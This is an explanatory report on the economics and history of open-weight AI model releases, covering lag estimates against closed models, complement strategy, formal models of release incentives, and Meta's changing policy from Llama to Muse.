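# Why developers behind the AI frontier release open-weight models, and whether they will continue

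## What are open-weight models, and who are the followers that release them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained weights anyone can download. Since 2023, a growing number of companies have released such models, including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and, in 2025, OpenAI. Some of these models were expensive to build. Other developers, such as Anthropic, keep their weights private and sell access to their models.

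### What is in the file

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for using them. The program turns text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer by layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. Training adjusts them in tiny steps until the predictions improve, and later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, write code and use tools. Finding the right weights accounts for nearly all the expense, and the result is an ordinary file that costs almost nothing to copy.

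The files are large but manageable. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. They take up 2.22 terabytes at two bytes each, and a compressed version takes up 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. Running such a model is harder than storing it, because the whole file should sit in fast memory. Ergo needs less computation than its size suggests, though, because it uses only 55 billion of its weights for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time, that runs on Apple's top desktop computers.

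Anyone who has the file can run the model without an account, per-use fees or the developer seeing their inputs. They can also train it further on their own data, which produces a derivative model. According to Amazon (2026), customers ask for control over hardware and customization. A company with enough computers can act as a hosting provider and sell access to another developer's model, within the licence's terms. Users can also try to train the model to stop refusing requests.

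With a closed model, the user sends text to the developer's computers and receives text back. The developer can filter requests, block an account, or change or retire the model overnight. It has none of this control over a model that users have downloaded. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it anticipated use "as a standalone model without system guardrails," according to the model card reproduced in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026).

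Downloaded weights are also only one part of a product. Claude Code, for example, combines weights with tools such as search and the software that connects them.

### Open weights and open source

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate and study the whole process. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 meet that standard, but Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi do not. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia has published much of their training data but not all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the formal definition of open-source AI.

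Analysts and developers use "open" loosely. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, calls a model "fully open" if it has an approved open-source licence, whether or not the data is released. Amazon calls Ergo "fully open-weights" although the licence is Amazon's own. Licences range from nearly unconditional ones to some that require large commercial users to get a separate agreement. Here "open-weight" describes any model whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence.

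A developer cannot withdraw model weights once it has published them. It can take down its own download page, but it cannot delete the copies other people have made. It can sue someone who breaks the licence, if it can find them. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which were meant for approved researchers, leaked, and Meta could not recall them. VentureBeat reported that US senators later wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the model's possible misuse in spam, fraud and malware.

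A company can release the weights of a closed model at any time, but it cannot take them back once they are public. When a company "closes", it withholds the weights of its next model.

### The followers

Most developers of strong open-weight models are followers, meaning that when they decide whether to release the weights, their best general model is behind the frontier (the best models available at the time). A company can stop being a follower. Meta is a borderline case. In October 2026, Lambert ranked Meta's closed Muse Wonder models behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

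OpenAI was never a follower in this sense. It published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5, a far stronger closed model, two days later. Google does something similar with its small Gemma models. A frontier developer that releases the weights of a lesser model makes a different choice from a follower that releases the weights of its most capable one.

The table shows the main releases. Most of the dates come from Lambert's timeline and the model database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

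| Developer | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (US) | LLaMA (Feb 2023, leaked), Llama 2 (Jul 2023), Llama 3.1 (Jul 2024), Llama 4 (Apr 2025), Muse Spark Open (Oct 2026) | Muse Spark (Apr 2026), Muse Wonder (Oct 2026) |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral 7B (Sep 2023), Mixtral (Dec 2023), Mistral Large 4 (announced Oct 2026, weights later) | Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen2.5 (Sep 2024), Qwen3 (Apr 2025), Qwen3.5 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3-Max (Sep 2025), Qwen 3.6 Plus (Apr 2026) |
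| DeepSeek (China) | V3 (Dec 2024), R1 (Jan 2025), V4 Pro (Apr 2026) | – |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2 (Jul 2025), K2.6 (Apr 2026), K3 (Jul 2026), K3.1 Pro (Nov 2026) | – |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (China) | GLM-4.5 (Jul 2025), GLM-5 (Feb 2026), GLM-5.2 (Jun 2026), GLM-5.3 (Aug 2026) | – |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss (Aug 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) and its successors |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo (Dec 2026) | – |

Meta was the leading open-weight developer at first, but Chinese companies have dominated since 2025. By Lambert's count, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one until Meta and the American start-up Reflection announced their models in October 2026.

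### How far behind they are

People usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models as the number of months since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Published estimates range from about two months to eighteen.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model lagged the best model overall by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compares models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the latest date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. Because the scores have error margins, Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled results and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's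 central score has to be strictly higher, the average lag is six months.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (151.6, April 2026) scored above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The margins around the Kimi and Gemini scores overlap, so the two models can count as level under the lenient rule but not under the strict one.

Epoch's average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports the gap only in points on its own index, where the best open-weight models scored 54 in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. Converting such points into months requires knowing how fast frontier models were improving.

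*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using a second Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which allows comparison over time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

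When Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by one day each day, as it always does until a better open model is released. Release-day figures therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than a daily average like Epoch's does. Raschka's release-day lags include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind the frontier in December 2024, level with Claude 3 Opus. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses four benchmarks from the period and finds the same model almost equal to GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

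Results also depend heavily on whether developers could see the test in advance. One way to measure the lag is to count the time from when a closed model first passes a score level to when an open-weight model reaches it, with levels usually set every five percentage points. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. By this measure, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones.

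The most likely reason is that developers of open models train their models harder for public tests, for example on practice tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch suspects the same, and warns that its estimate of four months may be too low. But private tests have two problems that would make the gap look wider than it is. Testers often run open models through outside hosting providers to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private mathematics benchmarks.

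Amazon's results for Ergo are consistent with the private benchmarks. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon picked those tasks, so Ergo's lead over the other open models is somewhat suspect. Ergo's 20-point gap with Opus 5.5 is more credible, because Amazon had little to gain from showing its new model so far behind.

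The highest figure is a judgement by Nathan Lambert, who builds open models himself, rather than a calculation. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he says open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. He thinks many of the closed models' most impressive gains do not appear on public benchmarks, and he expects the gap to grow. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, was easy when the finished answer contained most of what a student model needed. For agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, much of the value lies in the training environments, which developers can hide. Fields such as law and medicine also depend on data that nobody can collect from the public web. He later called the long-term trajectory more a question of economics than of ability, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026).

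Cloutier and colleagues see the opposite trend. They divide the history into eras, each beginning when a closed developer introduces a new kind of model, and measure how long open models take to match that first model. They found that open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents, and 6 months to match its contemporary GPT-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. However, this trend rests on only three eras, and closed developers have released better models by the time open ones match the first. Open models could therefore be matching each era's first model sooner while staying just as far behind the current frontier. Cloutier and colleagues also report that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their composite score, though they still prefer Fable for daily work.

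The gap also varies by skill. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind on computer security, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Nearly all these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, which may come long after the model is trained. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. The lag behind the best model inside a closed laboratory is therefore longer than any of these figures, by an amount outsiders cannot measure. For public models in December 2026, the lag seems to be about three months on broad indexes and perhaps six to ten months on unfamiliar work, though the second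 estimate is much less certain.

A gap in months measures how far a follower is behind the leaders, but not what its model can do. The level of capability that matters most for the future of open weights is transformative AI, which could do most of the work in research and in the economy, including improving AI. If closed models reach that level and the gap holds, followers will have transformative models of their own within months and can then publish or withhold the weights.

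## When does it pay a company to give its model away?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away something that was expensive to make and that customers might have paid for. The usual economic explanation, which predates language models, is that a company can profit from a free product if the product raises sales of something else or stops a rival from getting between the company and its customers.

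### The complement argument

Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, gave the best-known version of the idea in his Joel on Software essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002), where he tried to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. According to *Laws of Tech*, he probably took the idea from Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's book *Information Rules* (1999).

Complements are products that people usually buy together, such as cars and petrol. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people fly there and need hotel rooms, so hotels can charge more. Hotel owners should therefore want cheap flights, and any company should want its product's complements to be cheap. Complements are cheapest when many sellers offer interchangeable versions and compete on price. Spolsky concludes that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

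Microsoft did this with the personal computer. It licensed its operating system to IBM but kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. Those manufacturers copied IBM's machine and undercut one another, so more people bought computers and Microsoft sold more operating systems. Netscape gave away its browser to sell server software. IBM paid for open-source business software because it was becoming a consulting company, and consulting is a complement of business software.

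Spolsky also describes how Sun got it wrong. Sun made its money from hardware, but it promoted Java, which let the same program run on any manufacturer's machines and so made Sun's own product easier to replace. He admits, too, that Netscape's managers may have had no strategy and simply gone along with their programmers. Similarly, the fact that a model's release fits a strategy doesn't prove that the developer had that strategy in mind.

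Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, applied similar reasoning to Google in *The Freight Train That Is Android* (Above the Crowd, 2011). Google earned its money from search advertising, and that income was at risk because other companies controlled the browsers and phones people used to reach its search page. Google had to pay Firefox for sending it searches, and Verizon had once made Microsoft's Bing the default on its BlackBerry phones. Google gave away its own browser and phone operating system so that nobody else could charge much for such software or use it to steer people away from Google.

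Google even paid companies to use Android, by giving phone makers and carriers that took its version a share of the advertising revenue. Gurley called this arrangement "less than free" in Above the Crowd's *Google Redefines Disruption* (2009). A company that makes its money selling phone software cannot match a price below zero. When Google added free navigation to Android, shares in the navigation companies Garmin and TomTom fell by 16% and 21%. Google did not release the code for its search and advertising systems, which made the money.

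Gurley considered the strategy purely defensive. Techdirt's *Android, Economic Moats, And How Zero Marginal Cost Defenses Can Also Be Great Offenses* (2011) replied that free phone software also let people search in places where they couldn't before, which made the search business more valuable. This is the mechanism Spolsky described. A free layer can both defend a company's business and make it more valuable, but a company may get only one of these gains.

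The obvious complements of AI models are the computers that run them and the products that contain them. Spolsky thought hardware companies would find it very hard to make software cheap, because programs are not interchangeable and switching between them takes effort even when they are free. *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era*, on Matt Rickard's blog, argues that cloud companies now do make software cheap. Language models suit this strategy better than office software did, because many applications can switch models with modest changes.

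### The release condition

A company that has finished a model gains by publishing the weights if

C + I + T > S + R

where each term compares publishing with keeping the model closed:

- C is the extra profit on complements, such as advertising or cloud computing.
- I is the value to the company of improvements that outsiders make.
- T is the value of the researchers who join or stay because the company publishes its work.
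- S is the profit from model sales that the company gives up.
- R is the harm from helping rivals, who can host the model, build on it or learn from it.

This inequality is the release condition. C counts only the extra benefit that comes from releasing the model. It excludes the benefit an advertising company gets from having a good model in its own apps, because the company can use a closed model there. S is smaller than the company's whole revenue from the model, because the company can still sell access to a model it has published. Interconnects describes releasing the weights as "business suicide" for a company that sells hosted access, but also notes strong demand for the coding subscriptions of Moonshot and Zhipu, whose models are free to download. Most people would rather pay for a convenient service than run the model themselves.

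The condition leaves out training costs because the company has already spent that money. Those costs matter when it decides whether to build the next model, and Lambert's main doubt about the complement argument concerns this decision. He thinks few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, and that making a complement cheap is hard to justify when competing costs billions. A company that only wants cheap models to exist can wait for somebody else to publish one. The complement argument is therefore better at explaining why a company publishes a model it needed anyway than why it would build one to give away.

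A company cannot undo a release, so the gains have to exceed the costs by enough to make up for losing the option to wait. That margin is probably small for most models, because a model that is a few months ahead of the free ones will soon lose most of its lead anyway.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three companies each have a model better than the best free one but worse than the best closed one. An imaginary quality scale measures each model's lead over the free one in points. For each point of lead, publishing would cost a company $40 million a year in lost model sales and $10 million through help to rivals.

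The advertising firm earns an extra $20 million a year per point from giving its model away, because better free tools help people make more posts and adverts, plus a fixed $150 million from outside improvements and talent. The cloud firm earns $60 million per point from customers who rent its computers to run the model, plus a fixed $100 million. The third firm sells only models, so it has no complementary product and gains only the fixed $100 million.

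| Firm | Net gain from publishing, 1-point lead | 4-point lead | 10-point lead | As quality rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | +$120m | +$30m | −$150m | Closes above 5 points |
| Cloud | +$110m | +$140m | +$200m | Keeps publishing |
| Models only | +$50m | −$100m | −$400m | Closes above 2 points |

When the lead is small, the fixed gains matter most, and all three firms publish. As the lead grows, the amounts gained and lost per point come to matter more. A firm keeps publishing however large its lead only if its complement earns more per point than the $50 million it loses, and here only the cloud firm's does.

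That result is fragile, because customers can run open weights on anyone's computers. If half the customers choose a rival cloud, the cloud firm's gain drops to $30 million per point, and it too keeps its model closed above five points.

Now suppose that each firm overtakes the best closed model, and that lost sales rise from $40 million to $200 million per point because nobody sells anything better. The cloud firm would lose $1.4 billion a year by publishing a model with a ten-point lead, even if every customer used its computers.

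### Why the second-best model is cheap to give away

The jump in lost sales occurs because customers compare models by the value of the work they do minus their price. In another invented example, the best closed model does $100 worth of work a month for a customer, a follower's model $70 and the best free model $60. The leader charges $30, which leaves the customer $70 ahead. To match that, the follower has to charge nothing, even though its model does $10 more worth of work than the free one. If the leader raised its price to $35, the follower could charge $5.

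If the follower instead improved its model until it did $110 worth of work, and the old leader still charged $30, the follower could charge up to $40. A fairly modest gain in quality can take a model from nearly worthless as a product to very profitable. While the model is still behind, its owner gives up little by publishing it.

Real customers vary more than this. Some jobs are easy enough that several models do them equally well, so customers choose the cheapest. Some customers care how well a model handles their language or which country it runs in. So a follower can usually make some sales, but few customers will pay it the leader's price.

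Being behind also reduces the gains from publishing. If a better free model already exists, few outsiders will use or improve a worse one, so the developer's complements hardly benefit. A model meets the release condition most easily when it is better than the other free models but worse than the best paid ones.

### A model of the lead over free rivals

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) treats the trade-off as a game over many periods. The main player is a technology firm whose model is better than the best free one. The other players are software producers, who differ in how useful they find language models. The firm owns some of these producers, and the rest are potential customers. In each period, the firm either publishes its model permanently or keeps it closed and sets a price for access. Each outside producer then picks the model that brings it the most profit and decides how much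 computing power to use with it.

Models improve as people use them. If the firm publishes its model, everyone's work with it improves it, and the firm's own producers profit from the improvements. If the firm keeps the model closed, it collects fees, but outsiders who choose the free rival improve the rival instead. A firm with a closed model therefore charges less than the price that would earn the most today, because every customer it drives away helps the free model catch up.

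The main result is that the firm publishes its model when its lead over the free model is small and keeps it closed when the lead is large, since outsiders pay only for the difference. The lead at which it switches depends on the share of applications it owns. The incentive to publish is strongest when that share is intermediate, because a firm with few applications gains little from a better model and prefers to collect fees, while a firm that owns most of them can improve the model by itself and hardly needs outsiders.

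In the same analysis, if the open-source community is bad enough at improving models, the firm never publishes, however small its lead. A firm with a large lead would profit if the community became less effective, so it has a reason to lobby for restrictions on open models, while a firm with a small lead would rather support the community.

Habibi also lets the firm decide whether to build a model at all. As the free model improves, building a better one costs more, until only large firms find it worthwhile. This answers part of Lambert's doubt, but only for companies with many products to put the model in. Moonshot does not fit the pattern well. It is a start-up with few other products, so the theory predicts that it would keep its models closed once it had a real lead over other free models, but it still publishes its flagships.

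The evidence for the threshold comes from 86 models with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test marked out of 100. When a model led the best open model by 10 points, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish the weights. Once Habibi accounted for this lead, a model's absolute score made no measurable difference, which fits the idea that customers pay for how much better a model is than the best open one.

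For-profit developers were 14 to 18 points less likely to publish than others. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, the only large technology companies in the data, were 21 points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers, which put them about level with non-profit ones. The 21-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 9 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from 3 to 39 points.

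These are correlations, and causation may partly run the other way, because a company that already plans to sell its model has more reason to spend money on making it good. The data also predate most of the Chinese releases described earlier, so they mainly reflect the choices of American developers.

### What happened to research after LLaMA

Habibi also looked for evidence that outsiders respond to a release, which affects how much a company can gain from their improvements. Meta made LLaMA available to researchers on 24 February 2023. Habibi tracked activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, among about 6,400 people outside Meta who had contributed to the code behind papers on language models. He compared them with about 4,800 programmers who had worked on 20 popular projects outside AI.

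The researchers' activity dipped in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, and then climbed for several weeks. Relative to the other programmers, it rose by 40 to 140%, depending on the period and the method. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, which could have caused some of the rise, so Habibi repeated the calculation using only the days before that. The rise was smaller, 34 or 62% depending on the method, but still clear. In public code, activity rose significantly only among academics.

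Habibi is rightly cautious about attributing the rise to LLaMA. The researchers' activity was already growing somewhat faster than the comparison group's before the release, and Habibi had no data on who used the model. Because the comparison group worked outside AI, anything else that excited AI researchers that spring would also look like an effect of LLaMA. Even if LLaMA caused the whole rise, the rise shows only that researchers were more active, while the release condition depends on how much Meta gained from their work.

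### A model of keeping a customer

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) studies a developer that may lose its customer, a deployer, which is a company that builds an application on someone else's model. In the first period, the developer chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be, and the deployer decides how much work to put into adapting the model. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model at the low fee, and the deployer stays or switches.

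Openness here means anything that makes a model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. It encourages the deployer to do more with the developer's model, but some of what the developer publishes also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt. What holds the deployer back from switching is experience: the more it uses a model, the better it gets at adapting that particular model. It stays if

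kQ ≥ η

where k is how strongly the deployer learns from use, Q is the work it did in the first period and η is the developer's openness in that period.

When learning is weak, the developer gains too little from keeping the deployer, so it opens the model fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. When learning is stronger, the developer still charges the high fee but makes the model less open to discourage switching. When learning is stronger still, it charges the low fee and the deployer uses the model heavily. The experience gained from that use keeps the deployer from leaving, even though the model is fairly open again.

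In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, full openness is 1.5. The formulas imply that openness drops to about 0.3 when the developer first tries to keep the deployer, rises gradually to 0.4 as learning strengthens, and jumps to 1.1 when the developer cuts its fee. This pattern occurs only under certain conditions, because with some other numbers one or more of the three strategies never pays.

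In the model, a rule that requires full openness could also backfire. A developer that was charging the low fee to build loyalty can no longer keep the deployer, so it raises its fee while it can. The harm from the higher fee can outweigh the benefit of openness. But this problem may disappear if the deployer can transfer its experience to the new AI model.

Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the models fixed and leave out research spending, income from complementary products, additional entrants and safety. Their analysis also leaves out rival hosting providers, so a developer can be fully open and still charge a high fee. With published weights, another host could offer the same model for less. The results therefore apply more directly to sharing documentation and tools than to releasing weights.

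### A model with a regulator

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source, and the penalty for developers that fall short. The developer of a general-purpose model, called the generalist, then bargains with a specialist over how to split the revenue. The generalist chooses how open to make the model, from 0 to 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve it for its own field. Greater openness makes those improvements cheaper. It also reduces the generalist's share of the revenue, but improves its reputation and lowers its hosting bills.

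Without regulation, the generalist tends to close its model as the model's starting performance rises, because a strong model earns a lot without the specialist's improvements. Habibi reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which depends on the model's lead over a free rival.

The effect of regulation also depends on how well the model performs. With a weak model, the right penalty can push the generalist to open the model and leave both companies better off, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. With a strong model, regulation can at best move money from the generalist to the specialist. If the regulator demands a lot of openness but sets too small a penalty, the generalist pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, which helps neither company. If both the demand and the penalty are very high, the generalist may not release the model at all.

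Qiu and colleagues leave out competition between generalists and the safety risks of capable open models. They also treat the rewards of openness mainly as reputation, so their calculation doesn't directly include what an advertising or cloud company gains on its complementary products.

None of the three papers includes a better closed model, which is what most limits the price a follower can charge. Habibi's firm competes only with a free model, Xu and colleagues' developer competes with an entrant of equal quality, and Qiu and colleagues' generalist has no competitor. The papers therefore probably understate how often a follower gains by publishing its model, and how sharply its incentives change if it catches up.

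## Why did Meta open Llama, close Muse and then open part of it?

Meta has changed its policy on open weights twice, so its record helps test these theories. It published the weights of its flagships from July 2023 to April 2025, kept its next flagship closed in April 2026, and published the weights of an older model that October. Some of the reasons Mark Zuckerberg gave publicly for these decisions lasted better than others.

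### The argument over Llama 2

In November 2022 Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, released Galactica, an open language model trained on scientific texts. The model cited papers that did not exist, on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass, and FAIR shut it down after three days of criticism, as Goldman recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later. Meta was more careful with the first LLaMA, but when the weights leaked, the demand surprised its leaders. Developers wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives, urging them to release the model openly.

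The executives then held weekly calls about what to do with Llama 2. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, wanted a wide release. They argued that outside improvements (I in the release condition) would make the model better sooner and at lower cost, which would help Meta catch up with rivals that were well ahead. Other executives worried about future sales (S) and asked how Meta could ever charge for something customers were used to getting for free. They also worried about the legal consequences if somebody used the model for hacking.

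Zuckerberg consulted both camps and made the decision himself. LeCun remembers him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and for most commercial use. The licence restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mainly to deter Meta's largest competitors. So Meta was already trying to limit how much a release would help its rivals (R).

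For a while LeCun and Pineau seemed to be right. The largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models of 2024 on several benchmarks. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, told Goldman that Meta would probably have taken much longer to reach that level without the thousands of developers building on Llama. By late 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times, and Lambert estimated that over 90% of the open models in use were based on them.

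Then Llama 4 fell well behind its rivals, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes, even though Llama had the largest community of any open model. Meta responded by bringing in Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, to run its AI work as part of a $15 billion deal with Scale. It also hired researchers aggressively and rebuilt its models from the ground up. Llama 4 might have been worse still without outside help, but Meta evidently expected more from money, staff and computers than from relying further on the community.

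### The reasons Zuckerberg gave in 2024

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for Llama in a July 2024 open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that open models would give more people access to AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also acknowledged that Meta was not being altruistic, and gave reasons why openness suited its business. That week, The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported a simpler explanation from doubters, who said Meta had come late to AI and wanted to upset the market with a powerful free model.

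One of Zuckerberg's business reasons was to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem where they can restrict what we build." Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose app stores belong to Apple and Google, and he had long resented those companies' rules.

This is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but a closed one would protect it from rivals' rules just as well. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, which offered Llama to its customers, gave Goldman a reason to open it. If Meta gives good models away, he said, no company can gain a monopoly over access to AI. Google had used Android in much the same way. By 2026, however, Chinese developers were regularly publishing strong models, so Meta could get that protection without paying for it. Meta's independence was still a reason for it to want open models to exist, but a much weaker reason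 to supply them itself.

Zuckerberg also hoped that Llama would become an industry standard. On an earnings call that July, he compared it to Linux, the free operating system that broke the dominance of proprietary ones. Linux owes its position partly to steady new versions, but Meta published no successor to Llama 4 for sixteen months, and then used a new name, Muse. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka treats the return as the first since "the good old Llama days". Perhaps Meta decided that Llama 4 had already lost its chance to become the standard, which would have left little to defend. But a company that cared a great deal about being the standard would probably have kept publishing in the meantime, even if only a small model.

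The third business reason was that Meta did not sell access to models. Zuckerberg wrote that publishing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" as it would for a closed developer. Meta had $135 billion in annual revenue and none of it depended on charging for Llama, so S was close to zero. Of the three reasons, this one best explains the releases of 2023 and 2024, but it was no longer true two years later.

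### Closing Muse

Zuckerberg's support for open models had always been conditional. On a podcast in 2024, he said that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish. On 30 July 2025, with the overhaul under way, he wrote that advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source." In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to retreat from open releases, and noted that developers also have a commercial motive for keeping models closed, since rivals can copy or build on a published model.

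On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model and the first from Wang's new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this "a pivot from the company's prior open-source strategy." But Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

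Wang later said the decision was made for safety reasons. He told Bloomberg that the model had shown high risks early in training, "particularly around bio risk," in remarks that Telecomlive repeated. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* supports his account. Before Meta added safeguards, its testers judged that the model's chemical and biological abilities had probably reached the company's "high risk" category. With the safeguards in place, Meta considered the model safe enough to run in its own chatbot, but it could not have stopped people who downloaded the weights from removing those safeguards.

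The concern was probably real, since Zuckerberg had raised the possibility two years earlier and the test results were specific, but it was not the whole explanation. Two days before the launch, Axios reported that Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary as well as check for new safety risks before opening versions of the models, and that Wang expected some of the largest models to stay closed. Axios interpreted the plan as a hedge, with Meta open enough to attract developers but closed where its biggest models gave it an edge. In October Meta published the weights of a model from the same Spark line after extra safety training, so biological risk may explain why Meta waited, but it did not rule out a release.

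The commercial motive became clearer on 9 July 2026, when Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1. According to Quartz (2026), Meta had never charged businesses for a model before. It charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg said was about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. For the time being, Meta sold access only through its own website and refused to offer the model through outside platforms such as OpenRouter.

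Meta released Spark as a closed model in April, three months before it opened this business, so existing sales cannot have been the reason for closing it. But Meta was already running a private trial of Spark with selected partners, and developers do not usually run such trials unless they are thinking of selling. By July at the latest, Meta had the conflict of interest that Zuckerberg had attributed to closed developers in 2024, because anyone who could download its best model would have less reason to pay for it.

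How much Meta stood to lose is less certain. Zuckerberg complained that other laboratories' prices had "very high margins", and *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidize its models with advertising revenue. Selling a model very cheaply puts pressure on rivals' prices, much as giving it away does. Meta may have wanted to make AI models cheap as well as to profit from selling one. If so, paid access was a smaller break with the Llama strategy than it looked, although it still gave Meta a product to protect.

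### Opening the second-best model

Zuckerberg announced Meta's return to open weights on 10 August 2026 in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that the greatest danger from AI is that a few companies or governments will control it, and that wide distribution is the remedy. Most of the distribution he described does not require open weights. Meta would offer free versions of its products to billions of people and auction extra computing power. He also made a fairly modest promise about open models: "we will resume releasing some open source models soon."

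He explained the pause differently from Wang. He wrote that Meta could resume now that its new laboratory was "up and running", which suggests that the rebuilding had contributed to the pause. Both explanations could be true. He also sounded more relaxed about biological risk than in 2025. He noted that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and had rarely caused a serious problem, and said Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. He gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model met them.

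On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and can run on a laptop. It has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, which allows nearly any use, including commercial use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the licence a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta had little to lose from such generous terms. It had distilled Glimmer from the much larger Spark, which it continued to sell, and good free models of Glimmer's size already existed. Raschka notes that Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma 4 can take in twice as much text at once as Glimmer.

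The more important promise was to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. This was Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026). If Meta had published the weights that day, it would have been giving away its flagship again, as it did with Llama.

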